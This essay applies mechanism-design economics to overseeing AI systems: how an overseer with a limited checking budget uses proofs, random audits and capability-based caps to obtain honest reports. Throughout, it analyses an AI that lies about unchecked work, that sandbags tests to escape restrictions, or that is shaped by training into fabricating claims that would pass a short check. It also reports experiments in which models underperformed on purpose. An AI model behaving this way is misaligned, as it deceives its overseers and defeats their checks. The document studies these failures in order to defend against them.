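# Provable claims and costly checks: how an AI overseer with a limited budget can obtain honest reports

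## What problem does an overseer face when some AI claims can be proved and others only checked at a cost?

The economics of verification concerns those who have to rely on reports from someone better informed. An insurer learns about a loss from the customer who suffered it, and a lender learns from a firm how its project went. The informed party may gain by slanting the report. Whoever relies on it can confirm some parts easily, others only by paying for an investigation, and others not at all.

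Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, largely within mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules that lead to a good outcome even when people have private information and their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz started the field and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary for the public, includes the examples of sellers who overstate their costs to raise the price and well-insured workers who report sick to lighten their workload.

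Someone who hands work to an AI system is in much the same position as the insurer. The AI returns code, proofs or a literature review, along with statements about what it did, and it has information about the work that the recipient lacks. Economists call the informed party the agent and the other party the principal. Here the agent is an AI and the principal is its overseer, a person or system that decides which of the agent's claims to accept. Checking a claim takes time or money, and the overseer usually can't check them all.

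### Three kinds of claim

Cheap talk is a claim that costs nothing to make and that anyone could make, true or not. It can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that can offer an applicant, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job but does not know whether her ability is high or low. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can simply ask. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way. Rayco then learns nothing from the claim and still considers high and low ability equally likely. Rayco gets 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and 0 from a mismatch. It therefore always offers the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding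 one. An able Sally loses too, because she cannot convince Rayco that her claim is true.

In intermediate cases, such as when Sally wants Rayco to think she is only slightly more able than she is, vague statements can remain credible where precise ones would not. Farrell and Rabin take this result from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

An AI's statement about its own intentions seems to give an overseer no reason to change its opinion of the AI, unless the overseer has some other way to learn about those intentions. An AI with no hidden aims would say that it has none, and so would an AI with hidden aims that it could pursue better if the overseer trusted it.

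Hard evidence is a proof or certificate that the agent can withhold but cannot forge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory of AI oversight on such evidence. Its main case is capability. An AI that can solve a hard problem can hide this by failing on purpose, but an AI that cannot solve it cannot fake the solution.

A machine-checked proof is about as strong as evidence gets. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes out a proof in full, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Fourier transform of N samples, a calculation used in every mobile phone and MRI scanner, takes about N times the square root of log N operations in the standard theoretical model, compared with about N log N for the usual algorithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier,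 2026) describes how a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the Lean version within a day. The build took about four hours on one computer and showed no unfinished steps or added axioms. The checker also rejected a deliberately altered version of the theorem with the wrong exponent, and none of these checks required an expert's opinion of the mathematics.

The certificate covers only the formal statement. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody intended. A person still has to read the statement to check that. In the Fourier case, Maier reports that the formal statements match the paper, but they don't cover a corollary about multiplying polynomials. A reader who accepted the whole paper because of the certificate would be taking that corollary on trust. The manual also puts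 unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. The overseer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool confirms that the submission proves that theorem with no extra axioms. Forgery is then possible only if the tools have bugs or the trusted file contains a mistake.

Costly verification covers the many remaining claims, whose truth the overseer can learn by paying for a check. Townsend (1979) introduced the idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* to explain why a firm's bond pays a fixed sum however well the project turns out, even though the firm and lender could both gain from sharing the risk. In the model, only the firm sees the project's return unless someone pays for an audit. The payment must be the same for all unaudited outcomes, because otherwise the firm would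 report whichever of them required the smallest payment. An AI's overseer is in the lender's position, because an AI can get the treatment given to the most favourable unchecked claim by making that claim.

A statement that a literature search was complete belongs in this group. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in the summer of 2026, gave a Lean certificate for each of ten results, but it also stated that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, which no certificate can show. Specialists then read the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. A key argument about packing balls in high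 dimensions had appeared in 2016, and a central step in the group theory result combined papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its wording. The company made the statement, not the model, but an overseer would have to do the same checking if an AI reported "no earlier work found". Confirming such a claim means doing the search again, although a single overlooked paper is enough to refute it.

Kartik treats cheap talk and hard evidence as the two extremes of one model, in which speakers bear some cost for misrepresentation. An AI that training had made reluctant to state falsehoods would fall somewhere between them. That reluctance alone would not make its reports fully informative. In Kartik's model, speakers inflate their claims, and however high the cost of lying, some speakers with different private information send the same top message.

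### One hundred claims and eight hours

In a small example, an overseer sets an AI 100 tasks, and the AI submits 100 claims, one per task, that the work is done. Sixty are theorems with certificates, which a program can check using almost no resources. The other 40 are statements such as "I searched the literature on this question and found no earlier result". An expert needs an hour to check each of these, and the overseer has eight expert hours.

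The agent earns 1 for every claim that the overseer accepts, true or false, and 0 when it admits that it did not do a task. If the overseer checks a false claim and catches it, the agent loses L. The agent's gain from an accepted false claim, compared with admitting the truth, is g, and the probability that the overseer checks a given claim is q. In the example, g is 1, and if the overseer checks eight of the 40 claims at random, q is 8/40, or 0.2.

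Suppose the AI skipped ten of the 40 searches. If it admits this, it earns 90. If it claims all 100 and nobody checks, it earns 100. With eight random checks, the overseer will on average catch two of the ten false claims and accept the other eight. Whether that risk is enough to make the AI admit the skipped searches depends on how L compares with g.

The penalty L may have a ceiling. If an overseer can only reject the work and stop using the AI, the AI can lose no more than those two sanctions take from it. Economists call such a bounded penalty limited liability. The limit is less obvious during training, where the penalty is a number in a reward signal. Bergemann and colleagues point out that increasing such numbers need not cost money, and one of their examples sets no bound on them.

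The overseer can avoid using any expert time by accepting the 60 certified claims and discarding the other 40. This is safe, but it throws away every search the AI really did. Accepting everything keeps those searches, along with any the AI made up. The example is simpler than real oversight because it treats all 40 claims as equally important and, like Townsend, assumes that checks never err.

### The vocabulary of mechanism design

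A mechanism is the full set of rules linking what the agent submits to what then happens. In Hurwicz's original definition, as set out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Under one possible mechanism for the 100 claims, the overseer accepts each theorem whose certificate passes, draws eight of the other claims at random for the expert to check, accepts the remaining 32, and imposes L for every falsehood the expert finds. The checking rule is the part of the mechanism that sets each claim's probability of being checked, and it may depend on what the agent reported.

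The agent's type is everything it privately knows that matters to the overseer. In the example, the type is the list of which tasks it did. The certificates settle 60 entries, and each of the other 40 can be true or false, which leaves 2^40 possible types, about 1.1 trillion. In other settings, the type includes how capable the AI is or what it is disposed to do.

In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. One set of rules can have several equilibria, and some of them are useless. Farrell and Rabin note that talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her.

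A mechanism is incentive compatible if no type of agent gains by misreporting. This standard is demanding in the example because it must hold both for an AI that skipped one search and for one that skipped all 40.

The revelation principle states that if any mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, a mechanism that simply asks the agent for its type can produce the same outcome, with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. An overseer looking for the best mechanism can therefore consider only incentive compatible mechanisms of this kind. This works because the new mechanism gives an agent that reports its type honestly the same outcome as its best message under the old rules, so it gains nothing by lying. Hard evidence complicates this a little, because some types cannot send some messages. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for AI agents that can hide capabilities but not fake them.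 Their agents also act after they report, so the mechanism must deter an AI from feigning weakness and then doing something dangerous.

The principle does not let an overseer get honest reports without giving something up. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with Erika, who may sell a piano to Peter, when neither knows what it is worth to the other. If both are free to walk away, no rule can guarantee a sale in every case where Peter values the piano more. If their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule produces a sale only when Peter's exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. They lose the trades that would have gained them less than that because their valuations are private. An overseer should expect similar losses, in resources spent on checks or in good work turned away.

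Commitment is the overseer's ability to bind itself in advance to a mechanism, even if it would later prefer to depart from it. In the example, if the threat of checks has already led the AI to report honestly, the experts will find nothing in their eight hours of checking, and the overseer would rather use those hours elsewhere. An AI that foresees this has less reason to be honest. The revelation principle in its standard form assumes that the overseer can commit.

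### What it means for an AI to have incentives

The payoffs above are assigned to a machine, so it may be unclear what they measure. We can interpret them in two ways without settling whether an AI minds losing anything.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime to the training of language models. In Becker's account, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. The paper considers one model that answers questions and a second that decides whether an answer deserves a costly review. It calls a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, and it does not assume that the model reasons about rewards. On this reading, "the agent loses L" means that after a falsehood is caught, an update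 to the model makes similar falsehoods less likely.

The other reading concerns an AI's choices, whatever produced them. Bergemann and colleagues observe that if an AI chooses in a coherent and stable way, an outsider can describe its choices as if it were maximising some quantity. "Preferences" is then shorthand for that pattern. Economists treat people in the same way. An auctioneer, for example, can raise revenue without a satisfactory theory of how brains produce bids. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, but this is a forecast, and the reading describes an AI well only to the extent that its choices are coherent.

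On either reading, stating a rule does not ensure that an AI will respond to it. Suppose the overseer writes in its instructions that an expert will check eight of the 40 claims and that a caught falsehood carries a penalty of L. A person who reads that a false tax return brings a fine will usually take notice, because people dislike losing money. On the training reading, the overseer's sentence affects an AI only to the extent that past training has tied some behaviour to sentences like it. On the as-if reading, the quantity that fits the AI's past choices may not include L, or may fit only situations unlike this one.

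Bergemann and colleagues distinguish two routes by which an AI could come to report strategically. A model may understand its situation and see how a report will affect its later treatment. Selection may also produce strategic reporting without any such understanding, because developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, while undetected misconduct survives. This second route should worry an overseer who plans to rely on penalties in training. Penalising the falsehoods that an expert uncovers in eight hours might teach the AI to do the searches, or it might teach the AI to make up searches that a one-hour check would not expose. Only experiments can show which.

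## When can an overseer trust provable claims, and what should it infer from silence?

A certificate that passes its check settles the claim it covers, but a missing certificate is harder to interpret. If an AI submits a theorem without a machine-checked proof, or leaves a test result out of its report, it may be hiding a failure, or it may have had nothing to show. Two papers from 1981 analyze what a careful buyer should conclude when a seller says nothing about a product, and an overseer can reason the same way.

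### Why silence can mean the worst

Suppose an AI has written a program whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the overseer considers the four levels equally likely. The AI knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it. The overseer values the program at its expected quality given what the AI shows, and the AI wants that value to be as high as possible.

If the AI stayed silent at every level, the overseer would value the program at the average, 2.5. An AI with a program of quality 4 would do better to show its certificate and get 4. The overseer can predict this, so silence rules out quality 4, and the average of the other three levels is only 2. An AI with a program of quality 3 therefore does better to prove it. Silence then leaves levels 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the AI also proves quality 2. Only level 1 remains, so the overseer values a silent AI's program at 1. Economists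 call this process unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that could hold up to 100. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Buyers likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven". Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, on the grounds that if buyers can check a claim for free after the sale, an honest seller will guarantee it, and buyers will ignore any claim without a guarantee. The argument does not depend on competition or reputation, since it holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyer again.

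In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product, but cannot misreport them. Milgrom excludes the babbling equilibrium by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report, even an unexpected one. In every remaining equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, because the buyer treats missing data with "extreme skepticism".

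Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, much like an overseer with little time. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. An overseer with time to read three of an AI's ten test results could let the AI choose which three, and assume that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three. The overseer learns less than it would from all ten, but the selection does not mislead it.

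Both arguments require the listener to know that the evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer usually cannot verify that statement.

### When the agent may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation is that a manager may not have the information, and investors cannot tell that manager from one hiding bad news.

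We can add this to the example by supposing that the AI has no certificate in 20% of cases, whatever the quality of its program. An AI with a certificate for quality 1 now hides it, which accounts for another 20% of cases (a quarter of the remaining 80%). Half of the silent AIs are therefore unlucky, with an average quality of 2.5, and half are hiding a quality of 1, so the overseer should value a silent AI's program at 1.75. An AI with a certificate for quality 2 still does better by showing it, so unravelling reveals every certificate except those for quality 1. An unlucky AI with a program of quality 4 also gets 1.75, and can do nothing about it, because it can't prove that it tried to get a certificate and failed.

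If the AI has no certificate in half of all cases, the expected quality behind silence is about 2.17, so an AI with a certificate for quality 2 hides it too. It does so whenever certificates are missing in more than a third of cases. An overseer can therefore get more disclosure by making certificates easier to obtain, for example by giving the AI more time and computing power to translate its proofs into Lean.

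An overseer that is too trusting gets less disclosure. In the version where the AI always has a certificate, suppose the overseer values every silent AI's program at 2.5. It then sees certificates only for levels 3 and 4, and overvalues the other programs by 1 on average. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* describes the same effect in stock markets. When share prices do not fully reflect what a firm's silence implies, the firm is under less pressure to disclose and so discloses less.

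The AI may also influence whether it has any evidence. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies an agent that has to search for evidence before it can show any. An AI that expects its program to fail a test could skip the test and truthfully report that it has no result. If the overseer knows that the test exists, it can prevent this by making the test compulsory or running it itself.

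### Which agents can pass as which

In the example so far, each certificate identifies one level exactly, but evidence often only rules out some types. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, represent such evidence by listing the types that each type can claim to be. They ask when the revelation principle still holds under these limits on claims.

They find that the lists have to be nested, meaning that if type A can pass as type B, A can also pass as anything B can pass as. The relation "can pass as" must therefore be transitive. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces their counterexample, which we can restate with three types of AI and two levels of access to a computer system. Every type prefers full access.

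| True type | Can claim to be | Access the overseer wants to give |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | Restricted |
| B | B or C | Full |
| C | C | Full |

The overseer wants to give types B and C full access and type A restricted access. It can do this by giving full access only to an AI that claims to be C. Type C makes that claim truthfully, type B makes it falsely, and type A cannot make it. The overseer cannot get the same result from a mechanism in which every type tells the truth, because B would then have to get full access for saying "B", and type A would say "B" as well.

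The usual argument for the revelation principle fails here because the truthful version has to give B, for reporting "B", what it used to get by sending "C". Type A can send "B" but not "C", so the change gives it a new opportunity. If the relation were transitive, A could already have sent "C", and the change would have given it nothing new.

Strausz repairs the principle by separating what the agent says from the evidence it must produce. The AI can say it is any type, but the rules specify what evidence must accompany each statement. An AI that says "B" gets full access only if it produces the evidence for C. Type B can produce that evidence but type A can't, so B can now tell the truth. If an outcome that is bad for every type is available, an overseer that can't demand particular evidence can get the same effect by imposing that outcome whenever the AI presents the wrong evidence.

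In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) relate the nesting condition to what they call "normal" evidence. Evidence is normal if each type has a most complete body of evidence, meaning that any other type able to present it could also present everything else the first type has. This holds whenever agents are free to present all their documents at once, which an overseer can arrange.

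In their example of a failure, there are two documents, Q and R. Type X has only Q, type Z has only R, and type Y has both but can show only one. If the overseer wants to reward X and Y but not Z, Y must show Q, because Z could copy Y if Y showed R. If the overseer wants to reward Y and Z but not X, Y must show R, because X could copy Y if Y showed Q. So neither document can serve as Y's proof of identity in both cases. If the overseer wants to reward Y alone, neither document works, because X can also show Q and Z can also show R.

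Letting Y present both documents solves the problem. Limits on time or length can therefore make evidence less useful than it looks, and Bull and Watson suggest time limits as one reason evidence might not be normal in practice. An overseer that lets an AI attach only one test result to its report may be creating this problem. If the overseer cannot relax the limit, it can ask the AI for its type first and only then name the document it wants to see. An X that claimed to be Y would have a one in two chance of being asked for R, which it does not have. Bull and Watson show that, when evidence is not normal, an overseer never needs a more complicated procedure than this one, in which the AI reports, the overseer replies, and the AI then presents evidence.

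### An AI that would rather look weak

Unravelling depends on the agent wanting to prove what its evidence can prove. In Bull and Watson's example, an archaeologist who has a rare coin can produce it, but one who doesn't have it cannot prove that, because nobody can search every hiding place. Similarly, an AI can demonstrate a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If the four levels in the earlier example were levels of capability, and the AI wanted the overseer to think it weak, an AI at level 4 would keep quiet and an AI at level 1 could not prove that it was not at level 4, so the overseer's estimate would stay at 2.5.

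Bergemann and colleagues study this case. Their "verification order" places one AI above another if the first can pass every test that the second can. An AI can claim to be any type at or below its own position, and no other. The order is transitive, so it meets Green and Laffont's condition and the revelation principle holds. Two AIs with different strengths may be unranked relative to each other, and then neither can pass as the other. In their paper, a "report" can be a test score, an action proposed for approval, an interview or a track record, as long as the overseer's later decisions depend on it.

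In one worked example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, an AI has to choose an action of the right size. We can think of the action as a repair to a software system. The right size, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI sees it but the overseer does not. If the AI carries out a repair of size a, the overseer's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The AI's own loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is a bias of zero or more, so it prefers every repair to be larger than the right size by b. The AI's capability, c, is the largest repair it can carry out. The overseer cannot reward or punish the AI according to θ, but it can cap the size of repairs, and the cap can depend on the capability the AI has proved.

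If the overseer knew the AI's bias b, choosing the cap would be simple. A cap affects the AI only when it wants a larger repair than the cap allows. Raising the cap slightly helps when the right repair is larger than the cap, because the AI can then come closer to it. It does harm when the right repair is a little smaller than the cap, because the AI was already doing too much and will now do more. For a cap k larger than b, the net gain from raising it is (1 − k)² − b². This is zero at k = 1 − b, so the best cap for an AI with a bias of 0.35 is 0.65. If the AI's capability is below 1 − b, this cap has no effect.

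The AI can deliberately score below its true capability, however, so the overseer cannot use just any schedule of caps. Suppose a proven capability of 0.8 earned a cap of 0.8 and a proven capability of 1 earned a cap of 0.65. The stronger AI would deliberately fail the harder tests to get the looser cap. A schedule gets truthful reports if and only if the cap never falls as proven capability rises, because a lower score then never brings more freedom and no AI can fake a higher one.

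How much the overseer gains from testing depends on how bias varies with capability. Bergemann and colleagues allow a continuous range of capabilities, but an example with two equally likely AIs shows the logic. The weaker AI has a capability of 0.8 and the stronger a capability of 1. One has a bias of 0.05 and the other a bias of 0.35.

If the stronger AI has the smaller bias, the overseer wants to set a cap of 0.65 for the weaker AI and 0.95 for the stronger. The stronger AI gets the looser cap, so it has no reason to sandbag. The weaker AI would also like the looser cap but cannot pass the test for it. The overseer therefore does as well as if it had known both AIs' types from the start. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds whenever bias does not increase with capability.

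If the stronger AI has the larger bias, the overseer would like to set a cap of 0.8 for the weaker AI and 0.65 for the stronger one, but that schedule rewards sandbagging. The best it can do with truthful reports is to set a cap of 0.75 for both, which is too tight for the weaker AI and too loose for the stronger one. The overseer would have chosen the same cap without running any tests. In general, when bias rises with capability, the best schedule based on tests does no better than the best single cap.

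The table gives the overseer's average loss in each case, calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' formula.

| | Overseer knows the type | Best schedule based on tests | Best single cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | 0.0338 | 0.0338 | 0.0372 |
| Bias rises with capability | 0.0350 | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |

If the overseer ignored the problem in the second case and announced caps of 0.8 and 0.65, its average loss would be 0.0383. That is slightly worse than not testing, because both AIs would end up with the cap of 0.8.

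Bias might also be largest for AIs of middling capability. The best schedule then sets the same cap for a range of AIs in the middle and loosens it for those that can prove they are above that range. Testing helps in this case, but less than full knowledge of the AI's type would.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that make deployment depend on tested capability, and Bergemann and colleagues treat these policies as mechanisms of this kind. Under such policies, safeguards generally become stricter as capability rises. If those safeguards restrict what the AI may do, a higher score brings less freedom, which rewards sandbagging. As some evidence that models respond to this incentive, Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models underperformed when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions or to unlearning (training that removes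 a capability).

The example considers only caps, although another form of permission might do slightly better. It also assumes that the overseer can commit to the schedule, though *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) identifies a class of problems with hard evidence in which commitment is unnecessary. The most demanding assumption is probably that the overseer knows how much bias goes with each level of capability.

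### When certificates prove too little

If an AI could forge evidence of capability, the overseer would lose everything it gained from testing in the favourable example, where bias falls with capability. A weak AI might pass a hard test because it had seen the answers in training or because a stronger system helped it. In that example, the weaker AI would then get the cap of 0.95, and the average loss would rise from 0.0338 to 0.0372, the same as with the best single cap. Forgery is a bigger problem for capability tests than for Lean proofs, because a Lean proof is valid whoever wrote it. But a Lean proof is weaker evidence of the AI's own ability if the AI could have copied it.

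The assumption that AIs can always hide their capabilities may be too pessimistic. Bergemann and colleagues mention attempts to reveal hidden capabilities by adding a little noise to a model. If a method like this worked reliably, a strong AI could no longer pass as a weak one. The overseer could then use a falling schedule of caps, which would reduce its loss from 0.0378 to 0.0350 in the example where bias rises with capability.

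An overseer also needs to know what evidence could exist before it can draw conclusions from its absence. For the 60 theorems in the example of the 100 claims, it knows that a certificate is possible in principle, so it can ask for one and be suspicious if none arrives. But if nobody has thought to test for a capability, an AI that has it and says nothing looks the same as an AI that doesn't have it, and scepticism won't help the overseer work out what to ask. Even a claim that the overseer has thought of may be too vague to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A more detailed claim would be more informative, but a patient might need years of medical training to follow it.

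A genuine certificate can still do harm if it proves something other than what the overseer cares about. In the sandbagging example, the tests prove capability, but the overseer cares about bias. The tests help only because the overseer believes it knows how the two are related. Suppose it believes that bias falls with capability, and so caps the weaker AI at 0.65 and the stronger one at 0.95, but bias in fact rises. Neither AI gains by misreporting, because the cap rises with capability and the weaker AI cannot pass the harder test. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible, and every report is true. But the average loss is 0.0518, which is worse than with the best single cap, and worse even than the 0.0493 with no cap, because the overseer has given more freedom to the AI with the larger bias.

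Evidence about bias would have to come from somewhere else. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' framework to an AI that works over many periods, and separates verification from monitoring. Verification limits the claims that an AI can back up. Monitoring produces evidence about the AI's characteristics or behaviour, which the overseer can use to decide what to permit next. One test can do both. A coding test might prove that an AI can write a certain kind of program, and a record of how it behaved during the test might provide evidence about its bias. But the record would not prove that the bias is small, because an AI with a large bias might behave well throughout the test.

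Certificates help even less with the 40 literature searches. An AI could attach a log of its queries. If the AI could not edit the log, it would prove that the AI ran those queries, but not that it chose the right ones or read the results carefully. An overseer that assumed the worst whenever proof was missing would again discard all 40 claims.

Grossman considers a similar case, in which a buyer cannot verify how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. The equivalent for a literature search would be a penalty if somebody later finds an earlier paper that the AI missed. The overseer would have to wait for somebody to find one, or pay an expert to look.

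## How often must an unproved claim be checked for lying not to pay?

The overseer has no proof of the 40 literature searches, but it can still make false claims about them unprofitable. It has to check some of the claims, and the AI has to lose something when a check shows that one is false.

Consider one search that the AI skipped. If the AI admits this, it earns nothing for the search. If it claims to have done the search, it gains g with probability 1 − q, because nobody checks, and loses L with probability q. On average it gains (1 − q)g − qL. Lying therefore does not pay when (1 − q)g is at most qL, which we can rearrange as

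q ≥ g/(g + L).

If the overseer randomly checks eight of 40 claims, the chance q of checking any one claim is 0.2. An accepted claim is worth g = 1 to the AI, so each lie gains it 0.8 on average by escaping a check. The average penalty, 0.2L, must be at least as large, so the penalty L for a caught lie must be at least 4, or four times the value of an accepted claim.

The table shows how many checks, rounded up, the overseer needs for 40 claims when each false claim would gain the AI 1 or 10.

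| Penalty L | Checks needed if g = 1 | Checks needed if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 37 |
| 4 | 8 | 29 |
| 9 | 4 | 22 |
| 39 | 1 | 9 |

If L cannot exceed 1, the overseer has to check each claim with probability 0.5, so its eight checks can deter lying on only 16 claims. Spread over all 40 claims, eight checks give each a 0.2 probability of being checked, so the overseer would have to cut the reward for an unproved claim to 0.25. The expected gain from lying, 0.8 × 0.25, would then equal the expected loss, 0.2 × 1.

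A penalty slightly below 4 can deter a single lie but fail to deter many, because each extra lie lowers the chance that any one of them is checked. Suppose L is 3 and the AI skipped ten searches. If it lies about one of them and admits the other nine, the overseer spreads its eight checks over 31 claims, and the AI loses on average by lying. If it lies about all ten, the same eight checks are spread over 40 claims, and the AI gains 2 on average.

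The same thing can happen across a population. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they report and can audit only some of them, as with a US benefit for people who claim to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. Below a certain audit budget, everyone claiming to be the best-paid type is an equilibrium, because with so many false claims, each has little chance of being audited. For 40 claims worth 1 each, their formula gives a budget of 40/(1 + L) checks, or eight when L is 4.

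An overseer should also check slightly more often than the threshold g/(g + L), because at exactly that rate the AI does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth. In a worked example from Das and colleagues, the threshold is an audit probability of 1/4. At exactly 1/4, everyone might lie, and the agency's payoff could be as low as 0.25. With very slightly more auditing, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is close to 1.875.

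### From certain checks to random ones

In Townsend's main model, a check either happens for certain or not at all. The firm asks for an audit only when the project has done badly. It would not ask unless it then owed less than the usual fixed sum, even after the cost of the audit. The result looks like ordinary debt, with audits only in bankruptcy. In the insurance version, a deductible ensures that customers file claims, and insurers investigate them, only when losses are large.

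An overseer could copy this by giving every unchecked search the same credit, whatever the AI said about it. The AI could ask for more credit on a search, but the overseer would then always check that search. With eight expert hours, at most eight searches could receive the higher credit.

Townsend showed in the same paper that random checks can do better, and called this a major criticism of his main scheme. For example, suppose a project returns either 50 or 100, and the firm owes 60, or everything it has if the return is only 50. A firm with 100 that reports 50 and escapes an audit keeps 50 instead of 40, gaining 10. If it is audited, the lender takes everything, and the firm loses the 40 it would have kept by reporting honestly. Lying therefore brings no expected gain once the probability of an audit reaches 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2. A lender who audits every report of 50 does five times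 as many audits as it needs to.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) derives efficient schemes for extracting a payment from an agent of unknown wealth. An agent who reports more wealth pays more before any audit and is less likely to be audited. The schemes generally use random audits and give a rebate after an audit. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, credit this paper and Mookherjee and Png (1989) with showing that debt contracts are not always the best arrangement. Mookherjee and Png also found that it is worth rewarding taxpayers when an audit confirms their reports.

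Border and Sobel's agents face more audits when they report little wealth, because a rich agent would like to look poor. The pattern reverses when agents want to look good. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine students who mark their own home exams and a teacher who can have some of them repeat the exam under supervision. The teacher is more likely to check students who report higher grades. In both cases, checks are most likely for the reports that a dishonest agent would most like to make. An overseer of the 40 searches should likewise not check the AI's admissions that it skipped one.

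### Rewards for honest reports

With the reward for an unproved claim cut to 0.25, an AI that did all 40 searches would earn 10 for them instead of 40. That may be too little to get the searches done if they take effort that the AI would rather avoid or that training tends to eliminate.

The logic behind the cut is sound, though, because a smaller gain from exaggerating takes fewer audits to deter. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) considers how to divide an estate among claimants who may exaggerate what they are owed. The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. When each claim can only be high or low, this rule leaves the smallest possible gain from a high claim, and so needs the fewest audits on average. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies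 the case where there are fewer audits than agents, and also combines random audits with changes to what agents receive.

The overseer can instead reward the AI for admitting that it skipped a search. Meir and colleagues show why this matters when the worst penalty is losing the reward, using the example of a teacher who grades students on their own reports. If grades cannot go below zero and some students deserve zero, the teacher must check everyone to get exact grades and honest reports. But if the teacher gives a minimum grade γ to every student who reports γ or less, those students need no check. A student who reports a higher grade t must then be checked with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ), where ξ is how far below zero the teacher can lower a cheater's grade. When γ is zero, this is the deterrence condition again, with t as the gain and ξ as the penalty. On the distribution of scores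 in the SAT, a US college admissions test, the teacher could check 20% of students and overstate grades by less than 5% on average, even with ξ at zero.

With a penalty of 1 and eight checks, the overseer would have to pay 0.6 for each admission. An accepted lie would then earn the AI only 0.4 more than an admission, and if a check exposed the lie, the AI would lose the 0.6 as well as the penalty. But an AI that did no searches at all would collect 24 by admitting it.

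A third possibility is to pay little for an unchecked claim and a lot for one that a check confirms. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, study a government that buys from a contractor whose costs it does not know. The contractor can walk away even after an inspection, so the government cannot make it worse off than if it had never taken part. In the best mechanism, a contractor that is not inspected gets back only its reported costs. All its profit comes from a bonus it receives when an inspection shows that it told the truth. Whatever costs the contractor reports, inspection is never certain.

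The next table applies these schemes to one search. In every row, the overseer checks with probability 0.2, and an AI caught lying ends up with −1.

| Scheme | Unchecked claim | Confirmed claim | Admission | Average for a true claim | Average for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lower reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paid admissions | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
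| Bonus after a check | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

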